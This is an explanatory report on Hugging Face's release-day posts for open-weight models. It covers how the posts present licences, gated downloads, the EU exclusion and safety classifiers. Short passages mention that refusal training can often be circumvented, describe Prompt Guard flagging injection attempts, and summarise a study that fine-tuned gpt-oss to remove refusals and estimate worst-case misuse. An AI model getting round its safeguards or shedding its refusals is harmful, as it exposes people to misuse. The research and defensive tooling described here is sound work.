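# Hugging Face's release-day blog posts for major open-weight models

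## What the release-day posts are and what they contain

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models for download. When a large developer such as Meta, Google or OpenAI releases a model there, Hugging Face staff often publish a post on the company's blog the same day, announcing the model and explaining how to run it. The posts also cover the terms of use, usually in a sentence or two. The main posts run from Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 to Google's Gemma 4 in April 2026. Another, for Alibaba's Qwen 4, appeared on 4 December 2026.

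The website, called the Hub, hosts models, datasets and demos. Its catalogue page, Hugging Face's *Models*, lists about 3.2 million models. Most are open-weight, meaning that people outside the developer can download the trained parameters, the numbers that training produces. A model can be open-weight under any licence, even if its developer hasn't published its data or training code. Meta did not disclose Llama 2's training data anywhere, according to OSAI Index's *Llama 2*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models' openness. "Open source" is a stricter label, which in the Open Source Initiative's sense requires that anyone may use the software for any purpose.

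Each model on the Hub has a model card, a page that documents the model and includes or links to its licence. The licence sets out what users may do with the files. For example, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, on its card for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Some licences, such as Meta's for Llama 2, also bind users to an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Llama 2 is also in a gated repository, where users must log in, share contact details and accept the terms before downloading the files.

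### Why a new model needs new code

A downloaded model consists of files of numbers and a small configuration file that names the model's type. The numbers are useless until a program arranges them into layers and runs the computation in the right order. Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source Python library, supplies such programs for over 750 model types, according to *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026). If a developer changes a model's design, somebody has to write matching code before most people can use the files.

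If the transformers library lacks the code for a model, it stops with an error. Qwen warns on its Qwen3-4B model card that versions before 4.51.0 will give "KeyError: 'qwen3'". This happens because the library finds no entry for the model's type in its table of known types.

Llama 4 differs considerably from Llama 3, although both belong to the same family. *Welcome Llama 4 Maverick & Scout on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2025) explains that three out of every four layers in Llama 4 process text in separate blocks of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Every fourth layer has access to the whole text and does not use the usual method of marking each token's position. Code written for Llama 3 does not handle these differences, so Hugging Face and Meta prepared the code for Llama 4 together before the release.

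Code can also run and still be wrong. Ziadé describes a change made on 30 July 2026 to the code for T5, an older text model. As a side effect, the change let a related model, UMT5, look ahead during training at the words it was supposed to predict. Nothing crashed, and the bug stayed in the library's main version for almost two months. So when a post announces support "from day one", the code exists and loads the model, but it may take longer to establish whether every detail of the computation is right.

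### The posts, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral AI |
| February 2024 | Gemma | Google |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Meta |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Google |
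| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba |

The term "release-day" only loosely fits Hugging Face's Mixtral post, because Mistral, the model's French developer, released the weights as a torrent, a file-sharing download, days before either company published a write-up. In the meantime, the files were useful mainly to people who could write or adapt the code to run them.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face wrote release-day posts for Meta's 2026 models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported the release of Glimmer on 10 August, and Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) gave its licence as Apache 2.0. In October Meta put a much larger model on the Hub under Meta's own licence, according to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The headline of gen-ai.news' *Welcome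 Muse Spark Open* (2026) has exactly the form of Hugging Face's own titles, which hints at a post for that model but is too little evidence to include it in the table.

A release-day post is Hugging Face's account of another developer's model, separate from the developer's own documentation. The byline of the newest post, *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026), opens with two Hugging Face staff members, merve and Yakefu, but oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news item, attributes the post to Alibaba's Qwen team.

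The posts' structure has changed little. The contents list in the Chinese translation of the first one, Hugging Face's *Llama 2 来袭*, covers, in order, the reasons for interest in the model, a demo, inference (running the model to get answers), fine-tuning (further training on one's own data), further resources and a conclusion. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* adds sections on test scores and prompt format. The licence terms are placed less consistently. The Llama 3 post covers the licence in a paragraph at the end of the section on what is new, but tells readers to request access much later, at the start of the section on deployment. The Llama 4 post mentions the licence in the last sentence of its introduction to the models, and the need to accept it in a bullet point about downloads.

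### The gpt-oss post from top to bottom

The fullest example is Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), which opens with the models' sizes and the hardware they need. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and runs within 16 GB, which many consumer GPUs have.

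Both figures depend on how the models store their parameters. Most parameters take up four bits each, so 21 billion of them need roughly 10.5 GB. At the more common sixteen bits, they would need about 42 GB. Hugging Face gives a figure of about 48 GB for running the small model at sixteen bits, which leaves room for working memory. Both models are also mixtures of experts, meaning they use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. The larger model therefore computes with just 5.1 billion parameters at a time, although all 117 billion must be in memory.

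In the second paragraph, Hugging Face gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and quotes OpenAI's "minimal usage policy" in two sentences. The policy's main condition is that "you agree to comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face then says it is "super excited to welcome OpenAI to the community".

The overview then has two lists, on capabilities and architecture. They include two limits that matter even to readers with no interest in the engineering: the models handle text only, and their context, the amount of text they can take in at once, is 128,000 tokens. The rest is for people who write software. One item describes a change to attention that required new code. Models use attention to weigh earlier tokens against one another, and the weights ordinarily add up to one. OpenAI's models have an extra learned term in the denominator when calculating these weights, so the weights on actual tokens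 add up to less than one. Engineers at vLLM, a project that makes software for serving models, had to adapt a fast GPU routine to allow for that term. The overview ends with a chart of test results, and Hugging Face credits the numbers to OpenAI.

The first way of running the models is hosted inference. The user sends a request through Hugging Face's Inference Providers service to an outside company, such as Cerebras or Fireworks AI, which runs the model on its own machines. This part of the post is now out of date, because on 16 November 2026 the service switched to the router of another company, OpenRouter, which now picks the provider for language-model requests (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*).

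Instructions for running the models locally, on the user's own hardware, take up the largest share of the text. They begin with transformers and the libraries needed for four-bit storage. Without those libraries, or on a GPU that cannot use them, the model loads at sixteen bits. The small model then needs three times the memory, so anyone who bought a card based on the opening paragraph may not have enough. The text also covers faster routines for particular chips, AMD hardware, splitting the large model across several GPUs, and three other ways to run the models, which are llama.cpp, vLLM and a small server built into transformers. Hugging Face's llama.cpp team released version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026 and promised clearer version changes when an update breaks compatibility, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). Commands copied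 from an August 2025 post may need adjusting.

Two sentences on fine-tuning introduce a couple of examples built with TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The section on partners is nearly as brief and covers Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Dell Enterprise Hub, which lets companies run the models on their own Dell machines.

The evaluation section is useful because it contains scores that Hugging Face measured itself. The small model scored 69.5 per cent, plus or minus 1.9, on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 63.3 per cent, plus or minus 8.9, on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. The AIME25 margin is wide because the set has only thirty problems, so the score amounts to nineteen right answers. Hugging Face also warns anyone running their own tests that these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tight length limit cuts them off midway, which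 counts as a wrong answer.

The section then describes the chat format, the exact layout of messages that the models expect. The models' output is divided into "channels". One holds the reasoning, which is not meant for end users, and another holds the answer, so anyone building a product has to separate the two. OpenAI trained the models on conversations from which it had removed all the reasoning except the last piece. People who fine-tune the models should prepare their data the same way, with one training example for each of the model's turns. The section ends with sample code for letting the model call outside tools. The code fails as printed because it defines a function named `get_current_weather` but then passes an undefined name, `weather_tool`.

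The acknowledgements list dozens of people, including staff from commercial partnerships and the legal team. They also give Hugging Face's plainest description of its own role, which is to "enable the community to use these models effectively".

By a rough count that includes the code, about three quarters of the post covers running or adapting the models, including their chat format, and about 2 per cent covers the licence and usage policy. The post has no section on the models' safety, and it doesn't explain how OpenAI tested them for misuse or what filters to put around them. Its only assurance of safety concerns the downloadable GPU code, which Hugging Face's engineers built and tested, "so it's totally safe for you to use".

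### What to read first

The post's order suits a developer who has already decided to try the model. Someone still deciding is better off reading the licence paragraph first, then the licence itself on the model card, because a prohibited use rules out the model whatever its scores. Next come the capabilities list and the memory figures in the opening paragraph, which take a minute to check and rule out the model for anyone who needs images or has only a small graphics card.

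If the model is still an option after that, the choice is between hosted inference, local inference and a cloud partner. This depends largely on where the data may go, so whoever is responsible for the data should decide before an engineer compares speeds. This is also the stage to consider safety, which for gpt-oss means reading OpenAI's own documentation instead of the post. The evaluation section then helps readers test the model on their own tasks, which will be more informative than the published scores. The chat format details can wait until someone is about to write code, but that person should read all of them. Most readers can skip the architecture list.

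The comments under the posts are worth reading before running anything. One commenter on the gpt-oss post used the fast attention routine on an older type of GPU and found that the model "predicts stupid things". One of the post's authors replied that the routine works only on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Under the Llama 4 post, a reader reported that the sample script stopped with an error about the image processor, and posted the full message.

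## Checking what a post says about the licence and permitted uses

Readers can rely on Hugging Face's posts for the name of a model's licence, but much less for its conditions. This hardly matters for a model under Apache 2.0, because most company lawyers already know that licence and it doesn't restrict what anyone uses the model for. But Meta and Google wrote their own licences for Llama and for Gemma before version 4, so readers can't work out the conditions from the name.

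### Meta's conditions

The Llama 2 licence, reproduced in full in AboutCode's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement 2023*, lets people copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, for both business and research. The best-known exception is that a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release.

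The count of monthly users covers all the company's products, including those unrelated to Llama. It is taken only at the release date, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million keeps its rights to that version. A small subsidiary of a company over the limit has no rights until Meta agrees. Nearly everyone else can ignore the clause.

Ordinary firms are more likely to run into the ban on improving other models. The Llama 2 licence prohibits using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and models derived from it. Developers often have a large model write thousands of example answers and then train a smaller model on them. With Llama 2, they could do this only if the smaller model was also a Llama 2. The Llama 3 licence had the same clause, with an exception only for Llama 3, so on a literal reading developers could not use Llama 3's answers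 to train even a Llama 2 model.

Meta dropped the ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows the change by marking up one licence against the other. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* quotes Meta's reason, which was to enable "synthetic data generation and model distillation workflows". Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

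The Llama 3 licence also added two publicity rules. Anyone who releases a product that uses the model must prominently display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and anyone who releases a model made from it must start the new model's name with "Llama 3". For Llama 3.1, Meta shortened the wording to "Built with Llama" and "Llama", but extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. A firm may train a Mistral model on Llama 3.1's outputs, but if it publishes the result, the name must start with "Llama". In its answers to developers' questions, Meta describes this requirement more mildly as including "the correct attribution to Llama".

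### Google's terms for Gemma, and Apache 2.0

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, allow people to use, modify and redistribute the earlier Gemma models. Anyone who passes on Gemma, or a model derived from it, must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their contract with the recipient. Offering the model over the internet counts as passing it on. For Llama, Meta only requires redistributors to supply a copy of the licence.

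Google has never banned training other models on Gemma's outputs, but a model trained on those outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, and Google's terms apply to it too. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that it reasonably believes break the terms. It has no obvious way to do this to a copy on a user's own computer, so the clause probably matters most for hosted copies.

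Gemma's February 2024 terms also included a duty that Willison (2024) noticed on release day: "you must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison objected that a main benefit of running one's own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Stable Diffusion and BigScience licences already had similar wording. Google has since removed the duty, and the current terms merely allow it to update Gemma from time to time. Firms should keep a dated copy of the terms they accepted, because later versions may differ.

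Apache 2.0 lets people use the software for any purpose, and contributors license any patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. Anyone who redistributes the software must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licence.

### Forbidden uses

Meta's acceptable-use policy is part of the licence, so Meta may terminate the licence if someone uses the model in a forbidden way. Many of the forbidden uses are crimes, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but some are lawful. The Llama 3 policy forbids uses related to the military, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, as well as presenting the model's output as written by a human. An electricity company that wants to use Llama in its control room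 should read the policy before testing the model. Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others who want an exception to write to it, and decides case by case.

According to *Google Releases Open Source LLMs*, the uses Google prohibited for Gemma in 2024 included copyright infringement, other illegal activity, generating misinformation and producing sexually explicit content. Like Meta, Google prohibited some legal uses.

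Mistral AI set no acceptable-use clauses for Mixtral, according to *Mixtral*, a page by the IT firm noze. OpenAI's short policy for gpt-oss only requires users to obey the law.

### The posts beside the licences

For most models, the table below compares the licence with Hugging Face's release-day post. The Mixtral row instead uses Mistral AI's own announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023). The Gemma row uses the opening of a fine-tuning tutorial that Hugging Face (2024) published in Chinese two days after the release.

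| Model | Licence | Description | Terms named | Main terms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 community licence | "very permissive" | Commercial use allowed | User threshold; ban on improving other models; acceptable-use policy |
| Mixtral | Apache 2.0 | "permissive" | Licence name only | Standard notice duties |
| Gemma | Gemma Terms of Use | open-weight | None | Prohibited uses; duty to pass them on; latest-version clause |
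| Llama 3 | Llama 3 community licence | "permissive" | Redistribution and fine-tuning allowed; model name; "Built with Meta Llama 3" | User threshold; ban on improving other models; acceptable-use policy |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 community licence | "more permissive" | As for Llama 3, with shorter wording; outputs may improve other models | User threshold; acceptable-use policy; naming rule for models trained on outputs |
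| Llama 4 | Llama 4 community licence | "custom" | None, except that users must accept it | User threshold; naming and "Built with" rules; acceptable-use policy |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | "open-source"; "open-weights" | Usage policy, in full | Standard notice duties |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | "truly open" | Licence name only | Standard notice duties |

None of the four Llama posts mentions the user threshold or the acceptable-use policy. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission. Targett's trade-press article *Meta’s Llama 2 AI is free and not just for research* also called the Llama 2 licence "permissive", but gave the user threshold and the ban on improving other models in the same sentence.

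"Permissive" is also a misleading word in Hugging Face's Llama 3 post. Software developers normally use it for short licences with few conditions, such as Apache 2.0, and Mistral AI used it in that sense for Mixtral. A developer who reads it in the Llama 3 post could reasonably expect similar terms. "Custom", Hugging Face's word for Llama 4, is better because it gives readers no reason to assume particular terms. But the Llama 4 post names none of the terms, so readers learn less about a Meta licence from it than from either of the two earlier posts. It also leaves out Meta's exclusion of users in the European Union.

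The two more detailed Llama posts each contain a small error. Hugging Face wrote that explicit attribution was new in Llama 3 and "not present in Llama 2", but anyone redistributing Llama 2 already had to include a text file with Meta's copyright notice. Llama 3 added a requirement for attribution that the public would see.

Hugging Face's *Llama 3.1* (2024) describes the new licence as very similar to the old one "with one key difference", the permission to improve other models. Mitchell's comparison shows two more changes that affect users. First, the naming rule is wider. Hugging Face says that "derived models" need "Llama" in their names, but few readers would think this includes a Mistral model trained on Llama's answers. Second, the "Built with" rule now helps users by covering only products that contain Llama, instead of any product that uses it. For example, a website that sends its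 questions to a Llama model on another company's servers arguably uses Llama without containing it.

### Example: publishing a fine-tuned Llama 3

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on its own help-desk conversations and publishes the new model on the Hub. Under the Llama 3 licence, which Mitchell reproduces, the firm has eight duties:

1. Start the model's name with "Llama 3". "Llama-3-Helpdesk-8B" would do, but "Helpdesk-Llama-3-8B" would not.
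2. Display "Built with Meta Llama 3" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post or about page, or in the product documentation.
3. Provide a copy of the licence with the model.
4. Include a "Notice" text file with Meta's copyright line.
5. Follow Meta's brand guidelines when using the Llama name.
6. Obey the law, including trade rules, and the acceptable-use policy.
7. Keep the model and its outputs out of the training of any language model outside the Llama 3 family.
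8. Check that the firm and its affiliates had no more than 700 million monthly users in March 2024, and ask Meta for a licence if they had more.

The firm could learn the first two from Hugging Face's post. For the rest, Hugging Face refers readers to the official licence for "full details". This is sound advice, but Hugging Face doesn't indicate that those details include limits on use.

The seventh duty is probably the easiest to break by accident. A year later, the firm might want to switch to another developer's model and use its old help-desk model to generate the training examples. The licence forbids this, and an engineer who had read only the post would have no reason to check. The licence also requires the firm to cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim over the firm's use or distribution of the model. This isn't in the list because it is a liability rather than a task,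 but a company's lawyers would want to know about it early.

With gpt-oss-20b, the same firm would have four duties. It must include a copy of Apache 2.0, mark the files it changed, keep the existing notices and follow OpenAI's usage policy. Hugging Face's post covers only the usage policy, so it scores one out of four, the same proportion as two out of eight for Llama 3. The gap is much less serious here because the three missing duties don't limit what the model may be used for. They are also the same for every project under Apache 2.0, so a software firm has probably met them many times before.

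### The dispute over "open source"

Meta has called Llama "open source" since Llama 2, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, has objected for about as long. It calls Meta's usage "open washing". The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* gives three grounds: users are not free to run the model for any purpose, the licence discriminates against some users, and it restricts fields of endeavour, meaning the kinds of activity the software may be used for. The conditions above support these objections, since the 700-million threshold excludes particular companies and the acceptable-use policy excludes particular kinds of work.

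Meta's case is about the benefits of sharing. Soon after releasing Llama 2, Meta wrote that "we believe in open sourcing technology" and pointed to its experience with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the Open Compute Project, which shares designs for data-centre hardware. It also reported more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in a week. This may show that releasing the weights was useful, but it doesn't answer the objection from the Initiative, which is right about what "open source" means. PyTorch's licence has no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses, so it is open source in a way that Llama is not.

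Google was more careful in its Gemma announcement, which Virtualization Review (2024) quotes as referring to "safety-aligned open models" and, later in the same sentence, "the open-source community". Google used only the first term for Gemma, and with the two so close together, the choice looks deliberate. Some of the coverage still called the models open source, as the title *Google Releases Open Source LLMs* shows.

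Hugging Face's use of "open" and "open-source" varies. In the Llama 3 post, Hugging Face calls the model "open" and "open-access", and thanks Meta for making it available to the "open-source AI community". In the Chinese version of the Llama 2 post, Hugging Face recommends the chat model to anyone waiting for an open-source (开源) alternative to closed chatbots, though the translator may have chosen that word.

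The gpt-oss post uses "open-source" in its title and "open-weights" in its first sentence without explaining either choice. The closest it comes to an explanation is reporting OpenAI's view that the release was a step in its commitment to the "open-source ecosystem". Both labels are defensible. Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence, so "open-source" correctly describes what users may do. But the Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI systems also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. OpenAI released neither for gpt-oss, so "open-weights" describes the release as a whole more accurately.

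### Gemma's move to Apache 2.0

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. Companies that redistribute it no longer have to write Google's restrictions into their own contracts, and Google's list of prohibited uses doesn't apply. Under the old terms, Google could end a user's licence for any breach, and the user then had to delete every copy. The rights under Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, except that someone who sues can lose their patent licence. Google also gave up its claim to restrict use remotely, and its special terms don't cover models trained to imitate Gemma 4.

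Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* (2026) describes the models as "truly open with Apache 2 licenses". That is a fair description of the licence, but the openness doesn't extend to the training data, since Hugging Face writes later in the post that "we don't know what was the training mix".

Google still applies its own terms to older Gemma models and refers readers to a separate licence for Gemma 4. A company that fine-tuned Gemma 3 must therefore keep passing Google's restrictions on to its customers. To avoid those restrictions, it would have to start again from Gemma 4. If it trained the new model to imitate the old one, Google's terms would cover the new model too.

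## Getting access to the weights and finding the safety tools

Llama and the first Gemma models are in gated repositories, so users have to accept the licence before they can download the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss isn't gated, so anyone can download it straight away.

### From request to download

Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the company's guide to gated repositories, describes a process with six steps for the user:

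1. Log in to a Hugging Face account in a browser. A script cannot make the request.
2. Open the model's page and read the terms.
3. Fill in the form. The developer always receives the user's name on the Hub and email address, and may ask for more, such as a company, a country or an intended use.
4. Agree to the terms and send the request.
5. Wait for approval. This is automatic unless the developer has chosen to review requests.
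6. Create an access token, which works like a password for scripts, and run `hf auth login` on the computer that will download the model.

Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so a company's engineers can't share one approval. A user whom the developer rejects can't apply again unless the developer resets the request, so the form is worth filling in properly.

The wait for access varies by developer. When Meta released Llama 2, users had to apply on Meta's website, and Hugging Face's post told them to fill in a form on the Hub as well. Meta's page on the Hub later promised that "requests are processed hourly". That sentence predates *Update to include Llama 3.1*, an edit to the page's list of models by the Hugging Face employee pcuenq, and it was still there in *The Llama Family*, a version of the page from the time of Llama 3.2. But *Hugging Face*, Meta's page of download instructions,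 warns that the review "could take up to a few days". Google's *Gemma Model Card* promised that requests would be processed immediately.

Some users have complained about delays, as in the thread "Gated Repo Permission Still Pending for Llama-4", which appears in the same discussion list as *What is the minimum hardware needed to run Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct with vLLM?* In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had approval from Meta's website but still could not open the files on the Hub. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent. Anyone planning to download from the Hub should therefore apply there and get approval before renting GPUs.

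Hugging Face's posts could have made it easier to get access to the weights. The instruction to request access comes so late in the Llama 3 post that a newcomer who follows the post in order will run the first script and get an error. The instruction to log in comes even later, in a remark about fine-tuning. For Llama 4, Hugging Face (2025) rightly put the instruction to accept the licence before the code, but did not mention that approval might take time.

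### What a gate can and cannot do

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes release from access. Release concerns whether the developer has made the weights or another part of the system available. Access concerns what people need in practice to use it, including computing hardware, technical skill and a system that suits their purpose. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, whose release-day posts mostly improve access by helping people run weights that are already out. A gate reduces access by adding a condition to weights that the developer has released.

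The developer can download a list of applicants with their names, email addresses and request times, which helps show that a particular person agreed to the terms. It can also write to users, refuse them access or withdraw it later without notice.

But withdrawing access only stops further downloads. Files already downloaded keep working, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what it produces. Users may also pass copies on. For example, another organisation's page on the Hub has a copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*. Meta's terms still apply to such copies, though Meta may not know who has them. The licence on Meta's *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision* model card binds anyone who uses or distributes the files, even if they never clicked "I Accept". A gate is therefore a good way to inform people who intend to follow the terms, but it does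 little to stop anyone else.

### Example: a developer in the European Union

Meta's acceptable-use policy withholds the licence for Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. A freelance developer in Lyon therefore has no right to use Llama 3.2 11B Vision, even to read scanned invoices. The text-only 1B and 3B models remained available as usual, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

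Meta had announced the decision in advance. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists 68 cases in which developers delayed or withheld AI products there, and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law appeared to be the main obstacle. Images and audio seemed to face greater barriers than text, which is consistent with Meta restricting its vision models but not its text models.

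The Hub enforced the EU exclusion for Llama 3.2. Durner quotes the message on the vision models' pages: "Meta-llama has disallowed access to this model in the EU." In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, Molnar-Kalo asked Meta to lift the restriction, arguing that vision models do not in themselves conflict with EU rules.

Developers can switch on such a block for any gated model, and the Hub then works out each user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Meta's terms, however, depend on where a person lives or a company has its main office. The results can differ:

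| Person | Rights to Llama 3.2 vision models | Download from the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer living and working in Lyon | None | Blocked |
| Employee in Berlin of a US company | Yes, for the employer's work | Blocked |
| Employee of a Berlin company, working in Zurich | None for the company's work | Not blocked by location |
| Person in Lyon using a US company's app that contains the model | Yes, as an end user | Not needed |

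The US company can probably solve its employee's problem by having a colleague outside the EU download the files. The Berlin company is at greater risk, because its employee could easily mistake a successful download for permission to use the files.

The freelancer in Lyon may use other firms' products that contain the model. Building an invoice service on a copy hosted by a cloud company is a harder case, because the freelancer would then be a developer as well as a customer. Meta's published answers do not clearly cover this, so the freelancer should ask Meta or choose another model.

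Hugging Face covered the exclusion well in its Llama 3.2 post. The Chinese translation, *现在 Llama 具备视觉能力并可以在你的设备上运行* (2024), has a section whose heading means "Llama 3.2 licence changes. Sorry, EU :(". The section states who is excluded, explains that end users are not, and links to the licence and the acceptable-use policy. The freelancer could have read it in a minute and looked elsewhere.

Meta kept the same clause for Llama 4, as the policy text in ScanCode LicenseDB shows. The clause had a wider effect this time because Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a European firm can't use either model, even for text alone. Hugging Face's Llama 4 post, published about six months after the Llama 3.2 release, mentioned "easy access, exploration, and download" but left out the exclusion.

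The clause was not hard to find. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reported it three days after the release, and The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* also put the EU's exclusion in its headline. This is probably the most serious omission in the Llama 4 post, because Hugging Face had already explained the same rule to its readers once and because the rule determines whether the rest of the post is useful to a European company.

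It is unclear whether the Hub also blocked Llama 4 downloads from the EU. A Hugging Face employee, CharlieBoyer, made a small repository, *gated*, that combines the Llama 4 licence label with the setting for the EU block. This may have been a test, and it is weak evidence of the settings on Meta's own pages. European firms should go by the licence either way, since being able to download the model would give them no rights to it.

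### How safety classifiers work

A company that runs a downloaded model has to supply its own filters, such as a safety classifier, which adds a check outside the model. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse some harmful requests, but users can often get around that training, and the developer cannot know what each company considers unacceptable.

In a help-desk chatbot that uses Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, the application first sends the customer's message to Llama Guard. If Llama Guard labels the message "safe", the application passes it to the main model. The application then sends the model's answer to Llama Guard and shows the answer to the customer only if it is also labeled safe. Llama Guard only supplies labels, so the company's own code must handle unsafe messages, for example by showing a standard refusal.

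The labels depend on a list of hazards. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* lists self-harm, sexual content, false information about how to vote, and attempts to misuse a tool that runs code among the hazards for Llama Guard 4. Companies may need to adjust such a list. A publisher of erotic fiction, for example, would have to leave out sexual content. Hugging Face's Llama 3.2 post says that developers can change or leave out categories in the smallest Llama Guard 3.

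Prompt Guard, another Meta classifier, flags attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, including attempts hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. Google's ShieldGemma, like Llama Guard, checks text against a written policy on matters such as harassment or dangerous content. All these tools miss some of the text they should catch and flag some that is harmless, so a company should test them on its own customers' messages before relying on them.

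Running a safety classifier alongside a model takes extra memory. According to Hugging Face, Llama 3 8B takes about 16 GB at sixteen bits and runs on consumer cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090, which have 24 GB. Llama Guard 2 is a fine-tuned version of the same model, so it needs about another 16 GB, and the two don't fit together on one of these cards. At four bits they take about 7 GB each and do fit. The post doesn't mention that adding the classifier would double the memory needed. Meta's later Llama Guard 3 1B is much smaller, so it is easier to run beside another model.

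Customers who buy a hosted model may still have to do this work. Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E* warns that Google's ready-made Llama 4 service does not use Llama Guard, unlike its service for earlier Llama versions. Customers must set up Llama Guard separately and send it every prompt and response. Llama Guard accepts only 128,000 tokens and one image at a time, whereas Meta designed Scout for up to 10 million tokens and Google's service accepts three images. A company that uses Scout for very long documents would have to check them in pieces.

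### Safety tools in the posts

Hugging Face's Llama 3 post introduces Llama Guard 2, which it describes as "built for production use cases" and which classifies both prompts and responses. The Llama 3.1 post adds Prompt Guard, and the Llama 3.2 post describes two new versions of Llama Guard 3, one of which can check images. The Llama 4 and gpt-oss posts do not name a safety classifier.

| Post | Safety classifiers named | Used in the examples for running the model | Reasons given for opening the model card |
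|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2 | No | More on running the models |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama Guard 3, for images and for small devices | No | More test scores; how to use Llama Guard |
| Llama 4 | None | No | Prompt formats, images, memory-saving settings |
| gpt-oss | None | No | Hosted inference |

The Llama 3 post reasonably leaves the classifier out of its first example, a chatbot that talks like a pirate and whose answers only the developer sees. But the post does not mention Llama Guard again when it explains how to deploy the model on Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, Google Cloud and Amazon SageMaker, which companies use for products with customers.

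The Llama 4 post's omission of safety filters is partly excusable because Llama Guard 4 did not reach the Hub until 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA, more than three weeks after the post. But Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard were already available, and mentioning either would have told readers that they needed some kind of filter.

### Whether the model card is enough

A reasonable defence of the posts is that safety information belongs in the model card and the developer's guides. The developer ran the safety tests and can correct the card later, while few people return to an old blog post. Repeating that information would also make the posts much longer.

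The detailed safety section in Meta's card for Llama 3.2 11B Vision supports this defence. Meta writes that its models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add safeguards, including Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. It also warns that the model might identify people in photographs, and advises developers to test for this. The card for Llama 4 makes companies responsible for their own safety testing, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card*. The sample code on Meta's Llama 3.2 card doesn't include a classifier, and neither do Hugging Face's examples.

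The defence works only if readers reach the card's safety section. The Llama 3.2 post leads them towards it by referring them to the card for instructions on Llama Guard. The Llama 4 post recommends the cards for technical settings, so a reader could find those and leave without seeing the safety section. The access gate at least brings Llama users to the model's page, where they might notice it.

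Gpt-oss has no gate, so its users may never see the model page. They can run the script from Hugging Face's post, which downloads the model automatically. The post mentions the model cards only for hosted inference. A link to OpenAI's safety material would therefore have been more useful in this post than in any of the Llama posts.

That material includes an unusual study of misuse. Anyone with the weights can train a model further and remove its refusals, so testing only the released version would understate the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might, and compared it with other models. It was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields.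 It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the weights.

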